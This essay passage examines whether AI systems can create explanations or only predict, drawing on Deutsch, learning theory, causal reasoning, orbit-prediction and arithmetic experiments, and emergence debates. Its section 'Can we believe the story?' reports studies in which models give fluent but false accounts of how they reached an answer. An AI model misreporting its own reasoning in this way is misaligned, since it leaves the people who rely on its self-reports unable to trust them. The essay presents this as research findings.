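A bigger difficulty is that, in the eclipse example, the table scores better than the explanation by shadows for ten Saros periods of possible eclipses. The explanation requires the sizes and distances of three bodies, the tilt of the Moon's orbit and some geometry, which would take far more than 39 bits to state.

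A defender of the score can answer that we should judge the geometry on more than eclipse dates, because it also accounts for the phases of the Moon, solar eclipses, and where each eclipse is visible. Encoding the geometry once takes fewer bits than encoding a separate table for each. On this view, an explanation is what a learner gets by compressing enough of the world at once, and its reach shows up as the bits it saves. This is the best argument for the continuum view, but it also means that the score gives the right answer only when somebody has put the right data together.

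### Formulas for "hard to vary"

Deutsch rejects the idea that simple explanations are better. He points out, in a line Elton quotes, that "Demeter did it" is simple but very easy to vary. Several researchers have nevertheless tried to express his criterion, that a good explanation is hard to vary, in terms of learning theory.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, wanted criteria for judging explanations of how neural networks work. They score an explanation E by

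hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is a measure of how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, which means that no small edit to it raises the score.

With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, this is the negative of the description length. The repeating pattern scores −39 and the random rule −233. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add the word "local" because they compare an explanation with its own close variants, not with every rival. If we move one short gap in the repeating pattern to the next place, the pattern gets two gaps wrong in every Saros, and correcting 20 gaps takes about 180 bits. So the pattern is hard to vary. The formula also captures what is wrong with patching a failing theory, since a patch improves the score only if it saves more bits than it takes to state.

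The formula works less well on the myth of the seasons. Replacing Demeter with another god changes neither the fit nor the length, so the score stays the same. If a local maximum can include ties, the swap doesn't count against the myth. If ties are excluded, almost no explanation qualifies, because replacing "tilt" with "lean" in the astronomers' account also leaves the score unchanged. Before applying the formula, someone has to decide which edits change the content and which change only the wording.

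The formula does rule out the myth for another reason, since "winter comes once a year" is shorter and fits the dates just as well. But if the data contain only the dates of winter, the formula also rules out the explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis, for the same reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give equal importance to fruitfulness, which is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when it was proposed. That is close to what Deutsch means by reach, but nobody can calculate it when choosing between explanations.

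Elton proposed measuring two kinds of variability. One, internal variability, is how much we can change a model without changing its predictions, as when we swap one god for another. He would measure it by the size of the Rashomon set, the set of different models that fit the data equally well. Neural networks have large Rashomon sets, because two networks that start from different random numbers can be equally accurate but work differently inside. Elton knows of no easy way to calculate the size of the set.

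External variability is how much a model must change to predict new data. Elton would measure it by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into a good model of the new data. This measure counts only the change, so a long theory can still score well, and reach directly improves the score. Nobody can compute the exact length, so he suggests looking for the smallest change that brings the model within a chosen margin of error.

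Elton says that less external variability is better. This is right for actual events, such as Australia's opposite seasons. But Deutsch also favours the axial-tilt explanation of the seasons because winter in both hemispheres at once would have refuted it. A good explanation therefore needs little change to fit the real world and a great deal of change to fit most imaginary ones. Measuring this would require choosing which imaginary worlds to consider. Elton sees part of this problem. He suggests considering only data that physical processes could produce, because no model does better than any other when averaged over every possible set of data.

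### What learning theory assumes

Learning theorists have proved that short hypotheses tend to predict well. Leslie Valiant founded their theory in 1984, and it has the modest name of "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A learner sees *m* examples drawn at random from some source and looks for a rule that fits them all, from a list of *N* possible rules that includes the true one. Aaronson gives the proof in a few lines:

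1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of examples.
2. A bad rule fits all *m* examples with a probability of less than (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.
3. There are at most *N* bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits is at most *N*(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.
4. To make this smaller than δ, it is enough to have *m* = (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ) examples.

If the learner considers every rule that can be written in 100 bits, *N* is 2<sup>100</sup>, and about 7,400 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure of a rule that is right 99 per cent of the time. For rules of 200 bits, it takes about 14,300. This justifies preferring short rules without assuming that nature is simple, because there are so few short rules that one of them is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck.

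The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the rule. For some natural kinds of rule, a fast way of finding one would also break the encryption used on the internet. But Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback is that the proof requires future examples to come from the same source as past ones. This fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any that people had observed. Aaronson cites Deutsch's example of asking what would happen if the Sun suddenly disappeared, a case that nobody could draw at random from past observations. Aaronson calls it an outstanding open problem to find a model of explanatory learning that "is to explanation as the PAC model is to prediction".

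He saw some progress in the work of Dana Angluin, whose mathematical learners can ask questions and do experiments as well as receive examples. Norelli, Mariani and colleagues later took up the problem with neural networks in *Explanatory Learning* (2022). They built a game called Odeen, in which a secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", sorts rows of coloured shapes into two groups. The player sees 32 sorted rows and then has to sort 1,176 new ones. The machine must also learn the language of the rules, from 1,438 other games in which it sees both the rule and the sorted rows.

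Norelli and colleagues based their system on Popper's model. One network writes up to 300 guesses at the rule, a second applies each guess to the 32 rows, and the system keeps the guess that fits best. It found the right rule in 880 of 1,132 new games, or 78 per cent. A network of similar size that went directly from the examples to the answers found the right rule in at most 22.5 per cent, even when the researchers also trained it to write down the rule. The direct network still sorted 90.5 per cent of the new rows correctly, so anyone who measured only its predictions would have thought that it nearly understood the game.

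The guessing system could also apply what it had learned to a new phrase. The researchers left "exactly two" out of the training rules, which included "exactly one" and "at least two". The system still found 40 per cent of the new rules that contained "exactly two", compared with 4 per cent for the other network.

This is good evidence that guessing a whole rule and testing it can work better than gradually adjusting a predictor. But it doesn't solve Aaronson's problem, because every rule in Odeen comes from a grammar that generates about 25,000 rules, and a program that tried them all would win every game. The researchers also guaranteed that the 32 rows ruled out every rule but one. Scientists have no list of possible theories, and no guarantee that their data rule out all but one.

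### Two lamps

The most direct argument that prediction can't amount to explanation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he distinguishes three levels of question: what we can expect to see, what will happen if we do something, and what would have happened if things had been different. Pearl holds that answers at one level don't in general settle questions at the next.

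Suppose that two lamps, X and Y, are always either both on or both off, each half of the time. Perhaps X controls Y. Or perhaps a hidden device tosses a coin and sets both lamps. Someone who only watches will see exactly the same thing in both cases. Someone who switches X on by hand may not:

| | X controls Y | A hidden coin sets both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y is on when we see that X is on | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
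| Chance that Y is on after we switch X on | 1 | 1/2 |

Both chances in the first row are 1 because the lamps always agree. Watching for longer doesn't distinguish the accounts, since under either one a thousand observations take a thousand bits to encode, one for each time the lamps come on or stay off together. The account in which X controls Y is slightly shorter, because it has no hidden coin, so a learner that minimised description length would choose it even if it were false. The learner also couldn't choose between "X controls Y" and "Y controls X", which are equally long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of how well an explanation ties observations together doesn't distinguish the accounts either. It compares the probability of both lamps being on with the product of their separate probabilities, and log₂(½ ÷ ¼) is one bit in every case.

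Experiments have a similar limit at Pearl's third level. If half of the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and keep everyone else ill. The trial gives the same figures either way. But if Anna took the drug and recovered, she would have recovered without it only in the first case. Nobody can observe Anna both with and without the drug, so we need to know how the drug works to tell whether she would have recovered anyway.

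The first of two good replies on behalf of machines is that a machine can act. A robot that can reach the switch can do the experiment with the lamps, and twenty trials would almost certainly show whether the hidden coin sets both lamps. If it does, the chance that Y is on in all twenty trials is less than one in a million.

The other reply is that people write down what happened when they intervened. A language model only reads, but it reads drug trials, repair manuals and laboratory reports. Once the data include the sentence "we switched X on twenty times and Y came on eleven times", the account in which X controls Y no longer fits, and the shortest description of the data includes the hidden coin. Pearl's argument therefore limits what anyone can learn from certain data, but it doesn't show that a program that compresses data can't learn about causes.

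His argument shows that "the shortest program that reproduces the data" is an incomplete definition of an explanation, because which program that is depends on whether the data include the right experiments. A model can find the experiments for an old question in existing texts, but somebody has to think of the experiment for a new one before the data can include it.

Pearl's levels have also led to a theorem that partly provides what Aaronson wanted. In "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. So an agent can't predict well enough to cope with that many kinds of change without also having causal knowledge. But the theorem takes the list of variables as given, and scientists often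 have to invent the variables. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable result for a learner that invents its own.

### A network trained on orbits

Researchers can test whether a successful predictor has found an explanation on its own. Planetary orbits are an obvious test case, because astronomers had Kepler's accurate description of them decades before Newton explained it. Even here, what counts as an explanation depends on the comparison. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) treats Kepler's laws as the explanation and contrasts them with Gauss's calculation of where the asteroid Ceres would reappear, which fitted six numbers to 22 observations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats Kepler's laws as the prediction and Newton's as the explanation.

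Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, so that a position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters on 20 billion symbols to predict the next ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

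To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they gave it new tasks and a little further training. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few examples to work out forces, because the force follows from the masses and the distance:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers showed the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the planets in our solar system and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. Given the same examples, a very simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well, so the task was feasible.

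They then trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used another program to look for a formula that matched the network's answers. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different nonsense formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three did not contain the distance. The simple program with the true values gave Newton's formula every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for particular tasks. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks almost always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers had one of them reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong. The incorrect board usually allowed the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost much of the rest, much as the Babylonian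 table contained the dates of eclipses but nothing about shadows.

A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path around the sun, so nobody could work out a planet's mass from its path. One could object that the network did badly because the orbits lack this information. But in the test on our own planets, the researchers scaled the forces so that the mass no longer mattered, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other, but its formula, F ∝ m₁ / e<sup>r</sup>, was also wrong.

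Another objection is that the further training changes the network, so it may damage the structure the researchers are looking for. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". The paper also says that how such networks capture physical laws is intensely debated.

### Compact rules inside networks

Other researchers have looked inside trained networks and found compact rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised the examples and failed on all others, but after much more training on the same examples, it began to get the others right. The researchers found that it was turning each number into an angle and combining the angles with formulas from trigonometry. During training they had penalised large weights, which is a little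 like penalising description length. Without a penalty of that sort, the network did not move from memorising to getting the other examples right.

This shows that gradually reducing errors can turn a table into a rule, though it doesn't always. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb. Working out which rule a network uses is also difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same network and published incompatible accounts of how it worked, both of which seemed valid.

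In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) returned to the planets and attributed part of the failure of Vafa and colleagues' network to the bins. Before training, the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and even after training it represented space only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from small errors.

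These changes produced better predictions but not Newton's law. The researchers looked for quantities they could recover from a network's internal activity with a simple weighted sum. When the network received the last 100 positions, they could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). The network had become a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. When the network received only the last two positions, they could recover the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse only roughly.

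The same type of network can therefore hold either account, depending on a single design choice. But the choice of two positions comes close to giving the answer away. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The network already has the two positions, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. They also knew to look for the force inside the network, which did not output a law. They acknowledge that a machine physicist would have to do this search without being told what to look for. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023) had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

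The Newtonian network also made less accurate predictions than the networks that saw more positions, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out the noise. Someone who judged the networks only by their errors on these orbits would have kept the Keplerian one. A fairer comparison would include orbits of a new kind, such as that of a comet that passes the Sun once and never returns. Its path is not an ellipse, but the force on it follows the same law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would predict unfamiliar cases like this better, but they did not test it.

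## Can small improvements add up to a difference in kind?

Gradient descent improves a neural network by many small corrections, but the finished network could still differ in kind from the untrained one, because small steps can cross a sharp boundary. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of other bodies, a projectile that leaves the ground vertically at 10 kilometres per second rises about 25,000 kilometres and falls back. At 11 kilometres per second it rises about 187,000 kilometres before falling back, and at 11.1 about 410,000, slightly farther than the Moon, but at 11.2 it never comes back.

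The projectile crosses that boundary by gaining more of something it already had, speed. Turing's atomic pile works the same way, so the continuum view allows for sudden leaps. The gap view requires a boundary that more computing speed or memory cannot cross, though a small change of another kind might. Its defenders can accept that evolution or engineers could cross it in small steps. The two sides still disagree about whether engineers' current improvements to AI systems lead across it.

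### Numerals and counters

Deutsch uses the term "jump to universality" for cases where a small change makes a system's limited repertoire unlimited. One of his examples is the writing of numbers. If the highest Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, a clerk needs a thousand Ms to write a million. He can invent symbols for 10,000 and 100,000, but whatever his highest symbol is, he has to repeat it to write large enough numbers. Indian mathematicians used ten symbols, including zero, and a rule that a symbol's value depends on its place. Each extra place multiplies the range by ten, so a million takes only seven digits and no number needs a new symbol.

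A long enough row of strokes can also represent any whole number. The rule reduced the symbols needed to write a number *N* from about *N* strokes to about log₁₀ *N* digits. That is a difference between feasible and infeasible, which Aaronson thinks we have to treat as qualitative.

The change was less sudden than the word "jump" suggests. Babylonian astronomers already wrote their tables in a place-value system based on 60, but for a long time they had no sign for an empty place, so the same mark could mean 1, 60 or 3,600. In the third century BC, Archimedes devised names for numbers up to a 1 followed by 80,000 million million zeros. He could have extended the scheme indefinitely, but he stopped there.

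Computers are Deutsch's other main example, and a toy machine shows how small the change can be. Suppose a machine keeps whole numbers in counters, and can only add 1 to a counter or subtract 1 from it. It works through a list of instructions once, from top to bottom. A list of ten lines can't change a counter by more than ten, however fast the machine is and however much memory it has. Now let it also jump to another line, either always or only if a certain counter is at zero. Four lines are then enough to add any number B to any number A:

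1. If B is zero, jump to the end.
2. Subtract 1 from B.
3. Add 1 to A.
4. Jump to line 1.

In the 1960s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved that a machine of this kind with only two counters can carry out any computation, if the counters can hold numbers of any size and the input is suitably encoded.

Real computers came close to universality before anyone wanted it. Cooper (2015), in *The Machine as Data*, quotes Deutsch's account of three machines from the Second World War: the British Colossus, which broke codes, the American ENIAC, designed for aiming guns, and a calculator that Konrad Zuse built in Germany. Deutsch thinks all three had the technology a universal computer needs, but none was quite set up as one. After the war, ENIAC's users applied it to weather forecasting and the hydrogen bomb.

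Cooper, a mathematician, objects that universality "needs to be built in" and doesn't happen by accident. He thinks the crucial idea was Turing's design for a machine that handles instructions in the same way as the data they act on. He accepts that machines like Colossus may have been able to compute anything, but thinks people would have had trouble recognising this without understanding the design.

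ENIAC's history supports Deutsch's view that the last change can be small. It also supports the objection that AI researchers may already be building parts of an AGI, because engineers who wanted to aim guns had built nearly everything a universal computer needs. If Cooper is right, though, the researchers are unlikely to finish an AGI without knowing what they are building.

### Universal computers that explain nothing

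Language models have already made the jump to universality, as ENIAC did. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a very simple kind of computer. It reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, moves along by one symbol, and repeats. With 1,857 rules, it can imitate a universal Turing machine. The researchers found a prompt that made one of Meta's Llama 4 models apply every rule correctly, so the model is universal as long as the string can grow without limit.

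They then did the same with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained two helper networks to find a code for the symbols under which the untrained network's output matched every rule. This worked for several types of network above a minimum size. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't widen the range of what it can compute.

An untrained network can be a universal computer and still explain nothing. Deutsch would agree, since he thinks an AGI needs a particular kind of program. If there is a jump to explaining, it must be in the software. For numerals and counters, we can write down the rule that makes the difference. Nobody can write down such a rule for explaining, so Deutsch's examples show that such jumps happen but not that explaining requires one.

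### Half-understanding

Human evolution must have crossed whatever gap there is. Each of our ancestors differed from its parents by a few small genetic changes, and the earliest could not explain anything. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain arrived in a single step, when a small change had a huge effect, as adding the jump instruction does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought comprehension came gradually. His slogan was "competence without comprehension", according to *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Computers calculate without understanding arithmetic, and termites build elaborate mounds without a plan. Dennett held that comprehension is made of such competences.

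In earlier books, Daniel Dennett had described four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the failures. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad one without being killed by it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools from their culture, such as words and numerals. Each addition is useful on its own, so natural selection could have favoured each one whether or not it later led to science.

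Dennett also denied that there had to be a first creature that understood anything. He liked a puzzle by the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so it seems there can't have been any. The mistake is to demand a sharp line between mammals and their ancestors, because a long series of animals were more or less mammals. Understanding can also be partial. A child may know that the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses but not that the Moon's orbit is tilted. She can explain why eclipses happen but not why they don't happen every month.

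Half-understanding is real, but it is about how much of a subject someone understands now, while Deutsch's claim is about what they could come to understand. The child, unlike a termite, can learn about the tilt. Dennett's argument does undermine the inference that a wide difference between people and apes implies a sharp boundary between them. Cows and lizards also look sharply different when we can't see the animals in between, and our extinct ancestors left little evidence of how they thought.

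Deutsch has some evidence that small improvements don't add up without limit. In Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he said that whenever researchers simulate evolution on a computer, the simulated organisms improve for a while and then stop, whereas real evolution keeps producing new species. He first noticed the problem at a lecture about robots that had evolved to walk, sometimes in ways their makers had not foreseen. He realised that in a year or two the robots would be doing nothing new unless a graduate student had thought of it.

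The simulations' failure to keep producing anything new counts against the view that variation and selection are sure to lead somewhere new if they run for long enough. Natural selection does keep going, but it works without understanding, so a lack of comprehension can't be what stops the simulations. Deutsch says that nobody knows what they are missing.

The same dispute arises over the history of science. Deutsch sees another jump in the Enlightenment, when people began to look systematically for good explanations. *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* replies that the telescope depended on centuries of better tools and craftsmanship. It adds that the new methods stayed mostly within optics and astronomy at first, whereas a general change in thinking should have spread quickly to other subjects. This is good evidence that the causes built up slowly. However, the essay also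 claims that the separate strands reached "escape velocity" only when they came together, which implies a threshold below which progress would not have lasted.

### Changing the rules

Adding a Roman numeral and inventing place value seem to be different kinds of creative act. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three, which Oxford University Press, her publisher, describes as resting on different psychological processes:

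- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as when someone compares an atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as another tune in a known style.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

Boden's favourite example of changing the rules is August Kekulé's structure for benzene. Chemists had pictured carbon compounds as chains, and Kekulé allowed the chain to close into a ring.

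Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, restates this in terms of search, using three sets of rules. R determines what counts as an idea of the relevant kind, T is the technique a person uses to look for ideas, and E determines how good an idea is. An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach (R) but have very different techniques (T).

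Once the rules (R) are separated from the search technique (T), changing the rules looks less special. A new R might admit only one more idea, and a dull one, while an idea that the old R allows may be extremely hard to find. Reaching it may take a new technique rather than new rules. Wiggins then points out that R and T are themselves strings of symbols, which a program can search. Changing the rules is therefore also exploration, in a space of rules. He does think the searcher has to be aware of its own rules in some sense, because otherwise a good change is just luck.

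So changing the rules requires only search. On a universal computer, it stays within the space of programs, since, as *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out, such a system can already express every possible computation. But as with the library of all possible books, the difficulty is finding the right one. A program that changes its rules needs a way of choosing which rules to try, and it can judge a set of rules only by exploring what they allow. Judging 1,000 sets of rules at 1,000 trials each would take a million trials. Adding another level, with rules for making rules, could raise that to a billion.

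Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, answer Wiggins along these lines. They expect searching among rules to be much slower than ordinary search, and probably to need a different standard of success. They also doubt that anything prevented Kekulé from thinking of rings. They think rings were just so unusual that they were unlikely to occur to him, and that changing how one thinks changes which ideas are likely. They say people make such changes every day, as when a golf teacher tells a pupil to hold the club like a bird. If they are right, Boden's sharpest distinction is a matter of degree.

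Deutsch's requirement concerns E, the standard by which people judge ideas. Kekulé's rings were accepted under the existing standard because they accounted for the chemical data. Wiggins leaves open how discoveries change the standard itself. A program could also search among standards, but it would need a way to judge them. It would have to either use one fixed standard to judge the rest, like Schmidhuber's reward for compression, or revise each standard in light of the others, as scientists seem to do. Wiggins's argument therefore narrows the difference to how standards are judged, and it is still unclear whether one fixed standard is enough to create explanatory knowledge.

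### Fifty steps in a row

Even a sudden leap in performance need not involve new rules. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then *p*<sup>50</sup>:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
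| 99.9% | 95% |

Someone who tested the system only on whole tasks would see it fail almost every time and then, after a modest gain in accuracy per step, succeed more often than not. Having the system check its own work can have the same effect. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, detects every mistake and retries once, its chance of getting a step right rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 per cent.

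The arithmetic also makes the gap view precise. If one of the 50 steps requires an idea that the system has no chance of producing, the system will always fail, however reliable it becomes at the other 49. If it instead has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the idea on each independent attempt, it has about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 attempts, though someone would still have to recognise it. Testers could easily mistake the second case for the first, because the system would still have about a 99 per cent chance of failing all of its first hundred attempts.

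### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that larger language models had some abilities that smaller ones lacked, and they called these abilities emergent. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition, in which quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. On certain tasks, including some that needed several steps of reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a particular size and then did much better.

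In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If an answer counts only when every symbol is right, the score behaves like the fifty-step task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates their point with the probability a model gives to each correct symbol, which rises smoothly as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another explanation, that larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions.

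Later research has found some jumps that don't seem to come from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. Some abilities appeared only when the loss fell below a certain value, even with a smooth score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. That makes a scoring artefact less likely, but a sudden change in vocabulary is much less than a new ability to explain.

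The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a 113-hour clock is more informative, because they could see how it calculated its answers. Its score on new examples rose abruptly, but the trigonometric rule had been developing gradually inside the network since well before then. From the score alone, the researchers would have dated the change too late. So small improvements can produce a different kind of procedure, at least for clock arithmetic.

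### What a rising curve measures

The best-known measure of recent progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can reliably measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has also climbed steadily. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) put that model at 167, and GPT-5 had scored 150 about a year earlier.

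Fewer mistakes could account for much of the growth in task length. At 90 per cent reliability per step, a system has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 99 per cent the figure is 69, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693. Real tasks are less uniform, and a model that works for many hours must also detect when a plan has failed and try another, which is part of what Popper meant by criticism. But people chose the tasks and decided in advance what would count as success. The tests therefore don't measure whether a system can find a better problem than the one it was given, and its scores could keep rising even if it can't. Similarly, a plot of how fast ENIAC calculated tables for aiming guns would not have shown that it could also forecast the weather.

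## Testing whether a machine created an idea or was given it

Deutsch doubts that any test of behaviour could show that a program creates explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that someone who only watches a program can't tell how much of the knowledge in its answers came from the input and how much the program created. If a chatbot makes a good joke, the words on the screen are the same whether it thought of the joke or its programmer typed it in the day before. In the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form, he made a similar point about the mirror test, which psychologists use to see whether an animal recognises itself. Programmers could easily write a program that passes it, so a pass would be evidence about the programmers.

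The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme version of this argument in 1981. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a list of every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. A machine that looked up each reply in the list would pass, although all the intelligence in its replies would belong to whoever made the list.

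No list of every possible conversation could exist, even for short conversations. One of just 100 letters and spaces has 27<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Aaronson uses this to argue that a real program that passed the Turing test would have to do something other than look up its replies. His argument is sound for conversations but less helpful for ideas, because an idea takes far less space to store. A language model trained on texts about the equivalence principle can explain it in a million new wordings without having had any part in discovering it.

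### Is the gap view still testable?

If defenders of the gap view can always attribute a machine's good ideas to its input, nothing a machine does could count against their view. That would be awkward for followers of Popper, who wanted theories to be open to refutation.

Deutsch objects to tests with a pass mark fixed in advance. Turing's test needs a judge who can think, so nobody can automate it without already having a thinking program. Deutsch also sees no reason to expect that a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge unsure. A test of whether a program can set its own aims would be paradoxical, like a compulsory school exam in disobedience. But he agrees with Turing that "we'll know an AGI when we see one". He therefore accepts that people can recognise a thinking machine from evidence, even though they can't set the criteria beforehand.

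One reader in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* answered that an explanation of dark matter, unlike conversation, needs no human judge. This is partly right, since astronomers can test the explanation's predictions with telescopes. But their observations can't show whether the machine thought of the explanation or found it in an obscure article.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also proposed an experiment that could prove him wrong on a related question. He suspected that the robots that had evolved to walk got most of their knowledge of walking from the engineers, who had chosen the programming language and the starting program. The experiment would start from random numbers instead, and if the robots still learned to walk, he would be mistaken. This avoids his objection to behavioural tests because it removes the engineers' knowledge from the input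 before anyone looks at the behaviour.

### What would persuade Deutsch

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the exchange to 24 September 2025. Altman was in Berlin to collect an award at the headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Axel Springer's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

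Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it had decided to work on them, but its output would still look like a language model's. Deutsch agreed that this would persuade him. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI ...* reports that he called it a definitive test. The Decoder describes it as convincing evidence. That description fits better with his view that nobody can test for AGI the way they would test software.

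The quantum gravity example partly avoids the problem of the input. Nobody has a theory of quantum gravity, so nobody could have given the model one, though its training text would contain many of the parts. Deutsch also wants the story of how the model reached the theory. One reason is that people could run a machine a million times and pick out the one answer that works, and much of the judgement would then be theirs. The other is his view that thinking consists mainly of choosing what to think about. "How do we know that people are general intelligences?" he asks, and answers, "By telling their story." Einstein's story, which can't be seen in his final equations, includes a contradiction he took more seriously than most physicists did, two years spent on the wrong equations, and a return to an idea he had rejected.

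### Can we believe the story?

A language model's account of its own reasoning can be fluent but false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal workings of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In another study, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

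A model trained on hundreds of scientists' biographies could easily produce a convincing story about how it discovered quantum gravity. People's accounts of their own discoveries aren't fully reliable either. Kekulé said that the benzene ring came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but he told this story in 1890, about 25 years after he published the structure, and some historians doubt it.

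Historians of science prefer notebooks to memoirs. Einstein's notebook from 1912 and 1913 shows how close he came to the right equations before he rejected them. A machine could leave a better record than any scientist, including every prompt, abandoned attempt and message from a human helper. That record would show whether the model changed its answer during the run and who suggested what, but not what the model had already learned in training. Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, as Mossel complains, so researchers have to control what the model is trained on.

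### Training a machine on the past

A historical-cutoff model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers can test it on a question that was first answered after that date, so that they know the answer but the training text doesn't contain it.

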